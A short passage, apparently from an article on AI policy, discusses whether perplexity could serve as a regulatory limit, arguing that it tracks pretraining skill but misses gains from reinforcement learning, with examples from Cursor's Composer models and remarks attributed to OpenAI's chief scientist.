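A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures the skill that pretraining teaches, so a limit on it would mainly restrict imitation and would not directly restrict RL. Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 share a pretrained model, so testing that model would give the same perplexity for both, even though Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much RL and was much better at coding.

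Cursor's experiment with the Qwen model partly supports OpenAI's choice, because better prediction led to higher reward when the RL run stayed the same. But a regulator could not assume that every developer uses the same amount of RL. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from its internal code.
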